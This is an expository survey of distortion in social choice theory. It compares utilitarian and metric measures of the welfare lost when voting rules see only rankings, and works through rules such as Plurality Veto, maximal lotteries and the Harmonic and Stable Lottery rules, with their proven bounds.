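# Aggregating conflicting preferences when it is unknown whether they have a metric structure

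## Rankings, hidden intensities and the two ways of measuring loss

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. The members may be voters choosing a candidate, residents choosing a policy, or people judging which of several responses an AI model should give. Usually each member ranks the alternatives from most to least preferred, and a fixed procedure called a voting rule uses the rankings to pick a winner. Economists and political scientists have long compared voting rules by their formal properties, such as whether an alternative can lose because it gained support. More recently, researchers, mostly computer scientists, have studied how much total satisfaction a group can lose because its members reported only rankings.

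The loss arises because a ranking shows the order of a person's preferences but not their intensity. Two people can submit the same ballot even if one barely prefers their first choice to their second and the other would find the second unbearable. Some voting systems address this by asking people for numbers. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual reasons against doing so. People find it hard to construct a numerical utility (a measure of how much they value an outcome), stating one precisely takes effort, and comparing two options is much easier. The paper therefore treats the ranking as a stand-in for utilities that exist but that nobody has written down.

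*Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a 2021 survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, gives a two-alternative example of how much value can be lost when a rule uses only rankings. Of 100 voters, 50 prefer a to b and 50 prefer b to a. The ballots are symmetric, so a rule has no ground for choosing either. Suppose it picks a, but a's supporters barely prefer it and value each alternative at about 1/2, while b's supporters value b at 1 and a at 0. The total value is then about 25 for a and 75 for b, so b would have been worth three times as much to the group. Picking b would have been no safer, because the intensities could have been reversed.

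In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss and called it distortion. To keep distortion small, they assumed that a voter's utilities are the scores m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 0, where m is the number of alternatives. Boutilier and colleagues call this assumption extremely restrictive. Later work dropped it and split into two branches, one of which allows almost any utilities. The other began with *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015), which assumes that a voter's dissatisfaction with an alternative behaves like a distance.

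### The two definitions

Let n voters rank m alternatives, and write $a \succ_i b$ when voter i prefers a to b. A voting rule's only input is the preference profile $\sigma$, the collection of all n rankings. A deterministic rule returns one alternative. A randomized rule returns a lottery p, which gives the probability that each alternative wins. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) presents both versions of distortion for such rules.

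In the utilitarian version each voter i has a utility $u_i(a) \ge 0$ for every alternative, and these utilities sum to 1. They are consistent with the profile if $a \succ_i b$ implies $u_i(a) \ge u_i(b)$, so ties are allowable but reversals are not. The social welfare of an alternative is its total utility, $SW(a,u) = \sum_i u_i(a)$. The distortion of a lottery p on a profile is

$$\text{dist}^U(p,\sigma) = \sup_{u \text{ consistent with } \sigma} \frac{\max_a SW(a,u)}{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[SW(a,u)]},$$

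maximum welfare over expected welfare.

In the metric version the voters and the alternatives are points in one space with a distance d. Distances are symmetric, every point is at distance 0 from itself, and they obey the triangle inequality, $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$: a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The space may have any number of dimensions. A metric d is consistent with the profile if $a \succ_i b$ implies $d(i,a) \le d(i,b)$. Voter i's cost for a is $d(i,a)$, the social cost of a is $SC(a,d) = \sum_i d(i,a)$, and

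$$\text{dist}^M(p,\sigma) = \sup_{d \text{ consistent with } \sigma} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[SC(a,d)]}{\min_a SC(a,d)},$$

expected cost over minimum cost. In both versions 1 is a perfect score and larger is worse. For a deterministic rule the expectation is just the winner's total. The distortion of a rule, as opposed to its distortion on one profile, is the largest value over all profiles.

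The supremum ranges over every set of intensities that fits the ballots, so the measure is a worst case. It uses the worst case because rankings almost never determine which option is really best. In the metric version, Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl show that, for any profile, every alternative is optimal under some consistent metric unless all voters prefer the same rival to it.

Tutorial slides by Shah (2022), *Distortion in Social Choice & Beyond*, give an example with three voters and three alternatives. The first voter ranks them a, b, c, the second b, a, c and the third a, c, b. If the rule picks a, the worst case is that the first and third voters value every alternative at 1/3, while the second values b at 1 and the others at 0. Then b has a total utility of 5/3 and a has 2/3, a ratio of 5/2. The worst-case ratio is 7 if the rule picks b, and infinite if it picks c, because all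 three voters might value c at 0. So a is the single choice with the lowest worst-case ratio, but b could still have 2.5 times as much total utility.

Shah also states that the expectations in both formulas assume voters are risk-neutral, meaning that a 50% chance of an alternative is worth exactly half as much to them as the alternative itself.

### Why utilities sum to 1 and distances need no such rule

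Without some limit on the size of utilities, a rule that names a single winner has no finite guarantee in the utilitarian version. One voter might value their favourite at a million while everybody else's utilities are close to zero. That favourite is then the best choice by an enormous factor, and any voter might be the one with the million. Lotteries help only to a limited extent. Boutilier and colleagues consider a profile in which every alternative is some voter's first choice. Any lottery gives some alternative a probability of at most 1/m, and if the voter with the million favours that alternative, the loss is a factor of about m.

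Their remedy is to give each voter an equal pool of "utility points" to spread over the alternatives. They note that if one voter had 1 point for a and another only half a point for b, the first would have twice the influence on what counts as socially optimal. Gkatzelis and colleagues add that assuming equal totals does not restrict how people feel, because studying utilities that sum to 1 is equivalent to allowing any utilities and rescaling each voter's to sum to 1 before adding them across voters.

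Aziz's *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) collects seven arguments for normalizing utilities. Some are about fairness, since normalization gives every voter the same say and nobody gains by inflating all their numbers. Aziz calls another argument somewhat "self-serving", namely that researchers cannot prove reasonable guarantees without normalization. He also records the classic objection that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. Boutilier and colleagues concede much of this objection, writing that a person's choices between gambles can reveal the relative strength of their own preferences but offer little basis for comparisons across people.

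Aziz's seventh argument is meant to avoid the objection. If an outcome achieves at least a quarter of the maximum normalized welfare, then no other outcome gives every voter at least four times as much utility, with somebody getting more than that. This compares each person only with themselves, so it holds whatever units each person's utility is measured in. But it is a weak guarantee when people disagree. A voter whose first choice has won cannot get four times as much from anything else, so any alternative that at least one voter ranks first passes the test. The equal-say argument does more to answer the objection.

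When every voter has one point to divide among the alternatives, a voter who likes three of five equally and has no use for the others can give each of the three only 1/3, while a voter who values only one gives it the full point. Shah lists a different convention, in which every voter's best alternative gets 1 and their worst gets 0, so the first voter would give a full point to each of the three. Some of the proven bounds change with the convention, so "utilitarian distortion" always means distortion under a particular way of equalizing voters.

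Distances need no normalization. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the ratio of costs unchanged, so the overall scale does not matter. The triangle inequality also ties the voters' intensities to one another. Suppose one voter sits exactly at a and is 1,000 away from b. Then a and b are 1,000 apart, and every other voter's distances to a and b add up to at least 1,000. Anyone who prefers b to a must therefore be at least 500 from a. Because one voter's strong preference implies large distances for the voters who disagree, a single passionate voter cannot cause the problem seen in the unnormalized utilitarian version.

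### A thousand ballots and two stories behind them

The two versions can give very different results for the same ballots. The following profile uses a construction by Gkatzelis and colleagues with m = 5, n = 1,000 and alternatives A, B, C, D and X.

| Voters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 249 | A | X | B |
| 249 | B | X | C |
| 249 | C | X | D |
| 249 | D | X | A |
| 4 | X | any | A, B, C and D, once each |

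The positions the table leaves open do not matter. Only four of the thousand voters rank X first, but 751 prefer it to each of A, B, C and D.

In the first story, each of the 996 voters who do not rank X first gives utility 1 to their first choice and 0 to everything else. The four who rank X first are in fact indifferent and give 1/5 to each alternative. The welfare of X is then 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, while A, B, C and D each have welfare 249 + 0.8 = 249.8. Choosing X instead of one of them reduces welfare by a factor of about 312.

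No other utilities consistent with these ballots are worse for X. Every voter outside A's 249 supporters values X at least as much as A, so A's lead over X is at most 249 points. The four voters who rank X first must value it at 1/5 or more, so X's welfare is at least 0.8. The same argument works for B, C and D, so the utilitarian distortion of X on this profile is exactly 312.25.

The second story uses distances on a star, with X at the centre and A, B, C and D at the tips of four arms, each 2 units long. The 249 supporters of A stand halfway along A's arm, 1 unit from both A and X, and 3 units from B, C and D, because the path to those three goes through the centre. The other groups stand halfway along their own arms, and the four voters who rank X first stand at the centre, 0 units from X and 2 from everything else. These distances fit the ballots because ties are allowed. The total distance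 to X is 996 × 1 = 996. The total distance to A, and again to each of B, C and D, is 249 × 1 + 747 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 2,498. Now X is the best choice, and choosing A makes the total distance about 2.5 times as large.

So the same ballots fit both a story in which X is almost worthless but happened to come second on nearly every ballot and one in which X is a compromise that suits everybody tolerably well.

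The case for A is weaker than it looks from a loss of 312 in one story and 2.5 in the other, because the first number is a ratio of utilities and the second a ratio of costs, and the two are not on a common scale. Suppose we convert the second story into utilities by subtracting every distance from 3. X then has a total of 2,004 and A has 502, so choosing A loses a factor of about 4. If we subtract the distances from 10 instead, the totals are 9,004 and 7,502, a factor of 1.2. The gap between X and A is 1,502 units both times, and only the arbitrary zero point has changed. A metric distortion of 3 therefore cannot be compared with a utilitarian distortion of 3, and it makes no sense to add the two or take the larger. We can still compare rules within each version, and measure how close each rule comes to the best that any rule can achieve there.

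A lottery can limit the loss in both stories. Tossing a coin between X and A gives an expected welfare of 125.3 in the first story, a loss of a factor of 2, and an expected cost of 1,747 in the second, a factor of 1.75. The coin toss can do worse in other stories. If A's supporters are indifferent too, while those of B, C and D care only about their favourites, A and X each have a welfare of 50.6 against 299.6 for B, and the loss is nearly sixfold.

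The setting of a decision is a poor guide to whether preferences have a metric structure, as Gkatzelis and colleagues point out. Even when residents choose the site of a public facility, which seems the clearest case of preferences by distance, some may favour a site because it is on their way to work. Voters may judge candidates by ideology, but also by whom they trust or how their friends vote. The rankings do not settle the question either, since every set of rankings fits some metric. Researchers have found rules, both deterministic and randomized, with proven limits on the loss under both ways of measuring it, though these limits are looser in some respects than those of rules designed for only one.

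## What can be proved when preferences are metric

Suppose 100 voters split evenly between two alternatives, a and b, and a deterministic rule picks a. Suppose also that a and b are one unit apart, with b's supporters exactly at b and a's supporters midway between the two. These distances are consistent with the ballots. Each of b's supporters is at distance 1 from a and 0 from b, and each of a's supporters is at distance 1/2 from both. The total distance is 50 + 25 = 75 to a and 25 to b, so the winner's total is three times the loser's. If the rule picks b, the mirror image gives the same ratio. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl used this example to prove that no deterministic rule has a metric distortion below 3. The bound also holds with more alternatives, because the others can all be far away and ranked last on every ballot.

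*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) uses a two-voter version to show why lotteries might do better. In the example above, tossing a coin between a and b gives an expected cost of 50, twice the optimal cost of 25. No lottery can guarantee a smaller factor on this profile, because the alternative with the smaller probability may be the one with cost 25.

A majority vote between two alternatives never does worse than 3. Let w be the share of voters who prefer a to b. Those voters pay no more for a than for b, and the triangle inequality limits everyone else's extra cost to d(a,b). So SC(a) is at most SC(b) + (1 − w)n·d(a,b). But each voter who prefers a stands at least half of d(a,b) away from b, so SC(b) is at least wn·d(a,b)/2. Together,

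$$SC(a) \le \left(\frac{2}{w} - 1\right) SC(b),$$

and w = 1/2 gives a factor of 3. An alternative that beats every other in a majority vote (a Condorcet winner) therefore has a distortion of at most 3. The difficulty is that majorities can run in a circle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. Then there is no Condorcet winner.

### From Copeland's 5 down to 3

The Copeland rule elects the alternative that wins the most pairwise majority votes. If there are no ties and the winner loses to the best alternative, o, then it beats some third alternative that beats o. Otherwise o would beat the winner and everything the winner beats, and so would have more wins. Applying the majority bound to each of these two wins gives a factor of 9. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved a tighter bound of 5. Frank and Lederer (2024) report in *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*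 that 5 is also the best possible for deterministic rules that know who wins each pairwise vote but not by how much.

In 2019 Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang used the sizes of the majorities to prove a bound of 2 + √5, about 4.236. Their rule accepts an alternative if it meets one of two conditions against each rival. Either more than about 38% of voters prefer it to the rival, or more than about 38% prefer it to some third alternative that at least 62% of voters prefer to the rival. In the first case, the formula above gives the bound directly, with w = 0.382.

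Munagala and Wang, and separately David Kempe, also found a condition, based on pairing up voters, that would guarantee a factor of 3 if every profile had an alternative satisfying it. In 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah settled the deterministic case by proving that every profile does have such an alternative, even for a stronger form of the condition. Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and Kempe then found Plurality Veto, a much simpler way to pick one.

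### Plurality Veto on five ballots

Each voter gives one point to their favourite alternative. The voters then take turns, and each removes one point from their least preferred alternative among those that still have points. There are as many removals as points, so every alternative ends at zero, and the last to reach zero wins.

Take five voters. Voters 1 and 2 rank A, B, C. Voter 3 ranks B, C, A. Voters 4 and 5 rank C, B, A.

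| Turn | Strikes a point from | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Voter 1 | C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 4 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 5 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B wins with only one first-place vote. It is also the Condorcet winner, beating both A and C by three votes to two. Electing an alternative with so few first-place votes is safe when costs are distances, but can lead to very high costs when they are not.

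*Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) gives a proof of the bound that labels each point with the voter who gave it. When voter i strikes a point, the proof pairs i with the voter on its label, written π(i). In the example, voter 1 strikes a point that voter 4 gave to C, so π(1) = 4. Every voter strikes one point and every point is struck once, so each voter is the partner of exactly one voter.

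Let x be the eventual winner. It still had points whenever anybody struck, so voter i likes x at least as much as the alternative they struck, which is π(i)'s favourite. For any alternative o, then,

$$d(i,x) \le d(i,\text{favourite of } \pi(i)) \le d(i,o) + d(o,\pi(i)) + d(\pi(i),\text{favourite of } \pi(i)).$$

The last term is at most d(π(i),o), because nobody is closer to o than to their own favourite. So d(i,x) ≤ d(i,o) + 2d(π(i),o). Summing over all voters counts each voter's distance to o three times, so SC(x) ≤ 3·SC(o).

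The rule needs only a favourite and one veto from each voter, but the voters have to act one after another. Chen and colleagues also study a version that runs small elections in parallel, arranged in a tree. With at most r rounds of questions, its distortion is at most 2r − 1. Two rounds keep the bound at 3, but in the second round every voter must rank all the alternatives that any voter placed first. With three rounds, voters have less ranking to do, but the bound rises to 5.

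### Two older lotteries that also reach 3

Random dictatorship draws a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite. The Plurality Veto argument works here too, with a random voter j in place of π(i). Voter i's distance to j's favourite is at most d(i,o) + 2d(j,o), and averaging over all pairs again gives a bound of 3. When j = i, the winner is no farther from i than o is, which lowers the bound to 3 − 2/n. *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) attributes this bound to Elliot Anshelevich and John Postl.

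The bound is tight. Suppose a and b are one unit apart, with 99 voters at a and one voter midway between them who ranks b first. The voters' total distance is 0.5 to a and 99.5 to b. Random dictatorship elects b only 1% of the time, but its expected total distance is 1.49, or 2.98 times the optimum.

A maximal lottery is an optimal way to randomize in a game where two players each name an alternative and a random voter picks the one they prefer. No other lottery beats it in expected votes. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. Suppose instead that four voters rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A and two rank C, A, B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2 and C beats A by 5 to 4. In a three-way cycle like this, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9.

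For profiles with a Condorcet winner, the bound of 3 follows from the majority argument. Moses Charikar, Prasanna Ramakrishnan, Kangning Wang and Hongxun Wu proved it for all profiles in 2024, using a test that Frank restates and that also explains the later improvements. Pick a set I of alternatives that contains the best one, o. Imagine that every member of I sits at the same point as o and that everything outside I is one unit away. If the lottery p draws an outsider j, a voter pays extra only if they prefer every member of I to j, and then at most 1 extra. The average extra cost is therefore at most

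$$\ell_I(p) = \sum_{j \notin I} p(j) \cdot (\text{share of voters who prefer all of } I \text{ to } j).$$

A voter who ranks some outsider above o must be at least 1/2 from o. Let q(I) be the smallest share of voters who do this, over all choices of o in I. The average cost of o is then at least q(I)/2. So if ℓ_I(p) ≤ λ·q(I), the lottery costs at most 1 + 2λ times the optimum in this arrangement. Charikar and his co-authors showed that if a lottery satisfies this inequality for every I, the bound 1 + 2λ holds for all consistent metrics. A maximal lottery satisfies it with λ = 1, which gives a bound of 3.

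### How far lotteries get below 3

The even split shows that no randomized rule can guarantee a distortion below 2. In 2017 Ashish Goel, Anilesh Krishnaswamy and Munagala conjectured that some randomized rule achieves 2. Haripriya Pulyassary and Chaitanya Swamy disproved this with a profile on which every randomized rule has distortion at least 2.063. Charikar and Ramakrishnan independently disproved it with a stronger lower bound of about 2.1126.

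The upper bound took longer to improve, but the 2024 paper by Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu lowered it to 2.753 by mixing two rules. Their method runs a maximal lottery about 55% of the time. Otherwise it discards alternatives using a version of Munagala and Wang's test with a randomly chosen threshold, then elects a random voter's favourite among the rest. The mixture works because the second rule does well on the metrics where a maximal lottery has distortion close to 3.

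In August 2026 Frank reached 5/2 with a simpler mixture, as did Ye (2026) independently in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*. Their rule runs a maximal lottery half the time and a variant of Plurality Veto the other half. In this variant, which Frank calls Integrated Veto, all voters strike at once, continuously and at equal speed, and an alternative's chance of winning is proportional to its average score over the whole process. On the five ballots above, Integrated Veto elects A with probability 0.267, B with 0.348 and C with 0.385. The maximal lottery always elects B, so the mixture elects B about two times in three.

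Frank's proof takes a few lines once the test is in place. For a maximal lottery, ℓ_I(p) is at most q(I) and also at most 1/2. The second limit holds because no alternative beats a maximal lottery in expected votes. For Integrated Veto, ℓ_I(p) is at most q(I)². The reason is that as long as an outsider j has points left, every voter who prefers all of I to j must be striking some outsider, so outsiders whom many voters rank below all of I cannot keep their points for long. Writing q for q(I), the equal mixture satisfies

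$$\ell_I \le \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\min\{q, \tfrac{1}{2}\} \le \tfrac{3}{4}q,$$

so λ = 3/4 and the distortion is at most 1 + 3/2 = 5/2. Changing the weights cannot improve this. Ye constructs one metric on which the maximal lottery approaches 3 and the veto part approaches 2, and another on which these are reversed. Any weighting therefore has a distortion of at least 5/2.

Further progress came from changing the game behind maximal lotteries. One player draws k alternatives independently from a lottery, the other names a single challenger, and a random voter picks their favourite of all k + 1. The first player's optimal lottery is a stable k-lottery. With k = 1 it is a maximal lottery, and as k grows it approaches random dictatorship. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that k = 2 and k = 3 already give a metric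 distortion of 7/3.

Shah chooses the number of draws at random from 1, 2, 9 and 10, and gets a distortion of 2.1441. If a voter prefers the challenger to a single draw with probability r, they prefer it to all k draws with probability r^k. Cai and colleagues replace r^k with a continuous increasing function g(r), and a suitable choice of g lowers the distortion to 2.1248. Their proof uses the fact that a random voter's favourite among k + 1 draws from a stable k-lottery has the same distribution as a single draw. This lets them add a correction to each voter's inequality, because the corrections cancel on average. They also show that no choice of g gets below 2.1232, so closing the rest of the gap to 2.1126 will take a different kind of rule or a stronger lower bound.

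| Bound for randomized rules | Proved by | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2.753 | Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu | SODA conference and *Journal of the ACM*, 2024 |
| At most 2.5 | Frank; Ye | Preprints, August 2026 |
| At most 2.1441 | Shah | Preprint, 2026 |
| At most 2.1248 | Cai and colleagues | Preprint, 2026 |
| At least 2.1126 | Charikar and Ramakrishnan | SODA conference, 2022 |

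Among the 2026 results, 5/2 deserves more confidence than the two lower numbers, because two people proved it independently and a reader can check the argument by hand. The lower numbers depend partly on computer verification. Shah obtained all his proofs by guiding the language model GPT-5.6-Sol, then verified them himself. Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to the same model and later to GPT-6 Astra. Relying on computers and language models gives referees more to check, though it doesn't make the proofs wrong.

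The figures have also changed between versions. Shah's first draft had 2.3282, and Cai and colleagues credit him with roughly 2.136. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) gives Cai and colleagues' own bound as 2.13713, probably from an earlier draft. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) gives 2.1248 and lists nothing lower.

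All of these bounds below 3 rely on more than pairwise vote counts. A lottery based only on the share of voters who prefer each alternative to each other one cannot guarantee a distortion below 3. For deterministic rules with the same information, the best distortion lies between 3.1828 and 3.8284, according to Lin and Wang. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) had earlier shown that such rules cannot match the 3 that is possible with full rankings. Stable 2-lotteries achieve 7/3 with only a little more information, namely how often each alternative is the favourite within each group of three.

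### Do these rules have anything else to recommend them?

Frank and Lederer object that many rules built for this purpose have "little normative appeal other than their low metric distortion". Plurality Veto does not treat voters alike, because the order in which they act can change the winner. If voters 3, 4 and 5 go first on the five ballots above, voters 3 and 4 remove both of A's points, voter 5 removes B's only point, and C wins, although nobody has changed their ranking. Frank and Lederer prefer established rules that also do well on distortion. Random dictatorship gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences, and maximal lotteries always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Both have a distortion of 3, compared with about 2.12 for the newest lotteries.

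Kizilkaya and Kempe had already removed the dependence on order in 2023 by letting all voters strike simultaneously. However, as Rossi (2026) describes in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, this version can declare a tie between two alternatives even though every voter prefers one to the other.

The pairing condition itself causes this flaw. Suppose one voter ranks c, a, b, d and another ranks d, a, b, c. Each prefers b to the other's favourite, so b satisfies the condition that guarantees a distortion of at most 3, even though both voters prefer a to b. Nobody ranks a first, so a has no points and is left out of the pairing.

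Rossi's repair gives every alternative a small extra weight before the striking begins. If every voter prefers a to b, then b can no longer satisfy the condition, because a now has some weight and no voter likes b at least as much as a. The extra weight has to shrink as the number of voters grows, because Rossi also proves that a fixed amount raises the worst case above 3. With 100 voters and five alternatives, anything below 1/395 of the total vote is small enough. First-place shares are then whole hundredths, so such a small addition cannot qualify an alternative that failed the original condition. The repaired rule treats voters alike, never elects an alternative when everyone prefers some other one to it, and keeps the optimal 3. This answers the objection for deterministic rules on the two points that Frank and Lederer raised, but makes the count slightly more complicated.

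Another objection to lotteries is that voters may not accept a draw that could elect something most of them find intolerable. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* that any alternative a maximal lottery can draw has distortion at most 4 + √17, or about 8.12. They also show that a rule can draw the winner uniformly at random from a published list of fixed length and still have distortion below 3. Lin and Wang report that Jia and Peng have since brought the distortion of such rules as close to 5/2 as desired, using lists whose length depends only on the desired closeness and not on the number of voters or alternatives.

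## What can be proved when intensities are arbitrary

Plurality Veto's bound of 3 holds for any number of alternatives, as long as costs are distances. If voters' utilities can take any values that sum to 1, every guarantee gets worse as alternatives are added, and rules differ mainly in how fast this happens.

If the utilities don't have to sum to 1, the ballots are almost useless. As the first section explained, one voter with enormous utilities can then make the loss unbounded for deterministic rules and a factor of about m for any lottery. Choosing an alternative uniformly at random, which ignores the ballots, already limits the loss to a factor of m, because it picks the best alternative with probability 1/m. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, note that no rule improves on this by more than a constant factor. The results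 below therefore assume that each voter's utilities sum to 1.

### Plurality, and the price of naming one winner

Plurality elects the alternative with the most first places. With n voters and m alternatives, the winner has at least n/m first places. Each voter's values for the m alternatives sum to 1, so every voter who ranks the winner first values it at 1/m or more. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m². No alternative's welfare can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². Anshelevich and colleagues credit this bound to Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia, who published it in 2011.

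The exact worst case is about half as large, because a voter who ranks an alternative second can value it at no more than 1/2. Suppose all m alternatives get equally many first places and plurality elects a, whose supporters are indifferent and value every alternative at 1/m. Other voters give a nothing. Another alternative, o, gets a full point from each of its own supporters and half a point from each of the remaining voters, who rank it second. Then o has welfare n/2 + n/m² and a has n/m², a ratio of 1 + m²/2, or 13.5 for five alternatives.

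Plurality also has a better bound when there are fewer voters than alternatives. The winner has at least one first-place vote, so its total utility is at least 1/m, while no alternative's total can exceed n. The distortion is therefore at most nm, or 300 for three people choosing among 100 options. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives the same order of growth.

The worst-case loss of any deterministic rule grows at least on the order of m². The proof in Shah's 2022 tutorial uses a profile in which m − 1 alternatives share the first places equally and the remaining alternative, c, is second on every ballot. If the rule elects c, all voters may have put their whole point on their first choice, so c is worth nothing and the loss is infinite. If the rule elects one of the others, its supporters may be indifferent between all alternatives, while everybody else splits their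 point equally between their top two. The winner then has welfare n/(m(m − 1)) and c has nearly n/2, so the ratio of c's welfare to the winner's is 1 + m(m − 2)/2. For 100 alternatives this is 4,901, while plurality's worst case is 5,001, so no deterministic rule can improve much on plurality's worst case.

With four or more alternatives, c is also the Condorcet winner. When costs are distances, the loss from electing it is at most a factor of 3, but here the loss has no limit. The Borda rule, which scores an alternative by how often voters prefer it to the others, also elects c if the lower places are evenly mixed. Plurality avoids electing c because it ignores second places.

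### The Harmonic rule

A lottery can hedge between c and the alternatives with first places. Boutilier and colleagues proposed a simple way to do so, now called the Harmonic rule:

1. Each voter gives 1 point to their first choice, 1/2 to their second, 1/3 to their third, and so on down to 1/m.
2. Half the time, the rule draws an alternative with probability proportional to its points.
3. The other half of the time, it draws uniformly from all m alternatives.

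Write h(a) for the points of a, and $H_m = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$ for the number of points each voter hands out. The rule elects a with probability

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{2m} + \frac{h(a)}{2nH_m}.$$

Take the three ballots from the first section: a, b, c; then b, a, c; then a, c, b.

| Alternative | Points | Harmonic rule | Best possible lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.50 | 39% | 59% |
| b | 1.83 | 33% | 41% |
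| c | 1.17 | 27% | 0% |

The best single choice on these ballots, a, has a worst-case ratio of 2.5. The Harmonic rule lowers this to 2.17, and the best lottery, which Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues found by linear programming, lowers it to about 1.54. The Harmonic rule gives c a 27% chance even though all three voters prefer a to c, so moving that probability to a could not make the distortion worse.

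The bound relies on one observation. A voter's r-th choice is worth at most 1/r to them, because r alternatives are worth at least that much and the total is 1. So an alternative's points are never less than its welfare. Let o be the best alternative. The weighted half of the rule elects o with probability at least SW(o)/(2nHₘ), which contributes at least SW(o)²/(2nHₘ) to the expected welfare. The uniform half contributes exactly n/(2m), because the voters have n points of utility in all. A sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so

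$$\mathbb{E}[SW] \ge \frac{SW(o)^2}{2nH_m} + \frac{n}{2m} \ge \frac{SW(o)}{\sqrt{mH_m}}.$$

The distortion is therefore at most $\sqrt{mH_m}$. Since Hₘ grows like the logarithm of m, this is of order √(m log m).

The logarithm reflects a weakness of the rule, not just of the proof. Suppose all voters rank o third out of 100 alternatives and like only their top three, all equally, with the other 99 alternatives spread evenly over the remaining places. Then o is far better than any other alternative, but it gets only a third of a point from each voter, which gives it a 3.7% chance of winning. The rule's expected welfare is lower than o's by a factor of nearly 18.

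In return, voters have no reason to misreport their rankings. A voter's ranking only determines which alternatives get which points, and an honest ranking gives the most points to the alternatives the voter values most. Shah cites a 2018 proof by Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh that no rule that gives voters no reason to misreport can beat order √(m log m).

### The Stable Lottery rule

Boutilier and colleagues also built a more complicated rule whose guarantee is only slightly worse than order √m. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues then achieved order √m with the Stable Lottery rule, which uses ideas from the theory of electing committees. A rule risks a large loss if it is unlikely to elect any alternative that a large group ranks highly, because that group may be the one with strong preferences. The Stable Lottery rule therefore finds a committee of √m alternatives in which most voters find something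 they like, and elects one of its members at random.

Consider committees of √m members, where m is the number of alternatives and n is the number of voters. For an alternative o, a voter is unrepresented if they prefer o to every committee member. For some profiles, every committee leaves at least n/√m voters unrepresented for some o. But there is always a lottery over committees, called a stable lottery, that keeps the expected number of unrepresented voters below n/√m for every o. With 100 alternatives, the committees have ten members, and on average fewer than a tenth of the voters are unrepresented, whichever o is chosen.

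The proof uses a game like the one behind the stable k-lotteries of the metric case. One player picks the committee and the other picks o. By the minimax theorem, it is enough to show that the committee player has a good reply to any lottery over o that the opponent announces. The committee player replies by filling the committee with k = √m independent draws from that lottery. Then o is one of k + 1 draws from the same lottery, so a given voter strictly prefers it to all the others with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

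Half the time the Stable Lottery rule draws a committee from the stable lottery and elects a random member. The other half of the time it draws uniformly from all the alternatives. To bound its distortion, compare o with the combined welfare of a committee's members. An unrepresented voter values o at no more than 1, and every other voter likes some member at least as much as o. So SW(o) is at most the committee's combined welfare plus the number of unrepresented voters. Let E₁ be the expected welfare of the committee draw and E₂ = n/m that of the uniform draw. On average,

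$$SW(o) \le \sqrt{m}\,E_1 + \frac{n}{\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{m}\,(E_1 + E_2),$$

and the rule's expected welfare is half of E₁ + E₂. Its distortion is therefore at most 2√m.

With probability one half, both this rule and the Harmonic rule choose an alternative uniformly at random. This does no harm when intensities are arbitrary, but it leaves both rules with no bound on metric distortion, because the alternative chosen may be extremely far from everybody.

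### Why no lottery beats order √m

Suppose √m of the m alternatives share the first places equally. With 100 alternatives and 1,000 voters, ten alternatives have 100 first places each. Any lottery gives at least one of these ten, say o, a probability of 10% or less. Suppose o's supporters give it their full point and the other 900 voters are indifferent between all alternatives. Then o has welfare 100 + 9 = 109 and every other alternative has 9. The lottery's expected welfare is at most 0.1 × 109 + 0.9 × 9 = 19, so o's welfare is at least 5.7 times as high.

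For general m, o has welfare of about n/√m, the other alternatives have about n/m each, and the lottery gets about 2n/m, so the ratio is at least √m/2. This lower bound, from Boutilier and colleagues, is a quarter of the Stable Lottery rule's upper bound.

The first three rows below give the growth alone, with constants omitted, and the others include the constants.

| | m = 5 | m = 25 | m = 100 |
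|---|---|---|---|
| m² | 25 | 625 | 10,000 |
| √(m log m), natural logarithm | 2.8 | 9.0 | 21.5 |
| √m | 2.2 | 5 | 10 |
| Plurality, exact worst case | 13.5 | 313.5 | 5,001 |
| Any deterministic rule, at least | 8.5 | 288.5 | 4,901 |
| Harmonic rule, at most | 3.4 | 9.8 | 22.8 |
| Stable Lottery rule, at most | – | 10 | 20 |
| Any lottery, at least | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.7 |

(The dash is there because √5 is not a possible committee size, and the 2.3 comes from a stronger computed bound, discussed next.)

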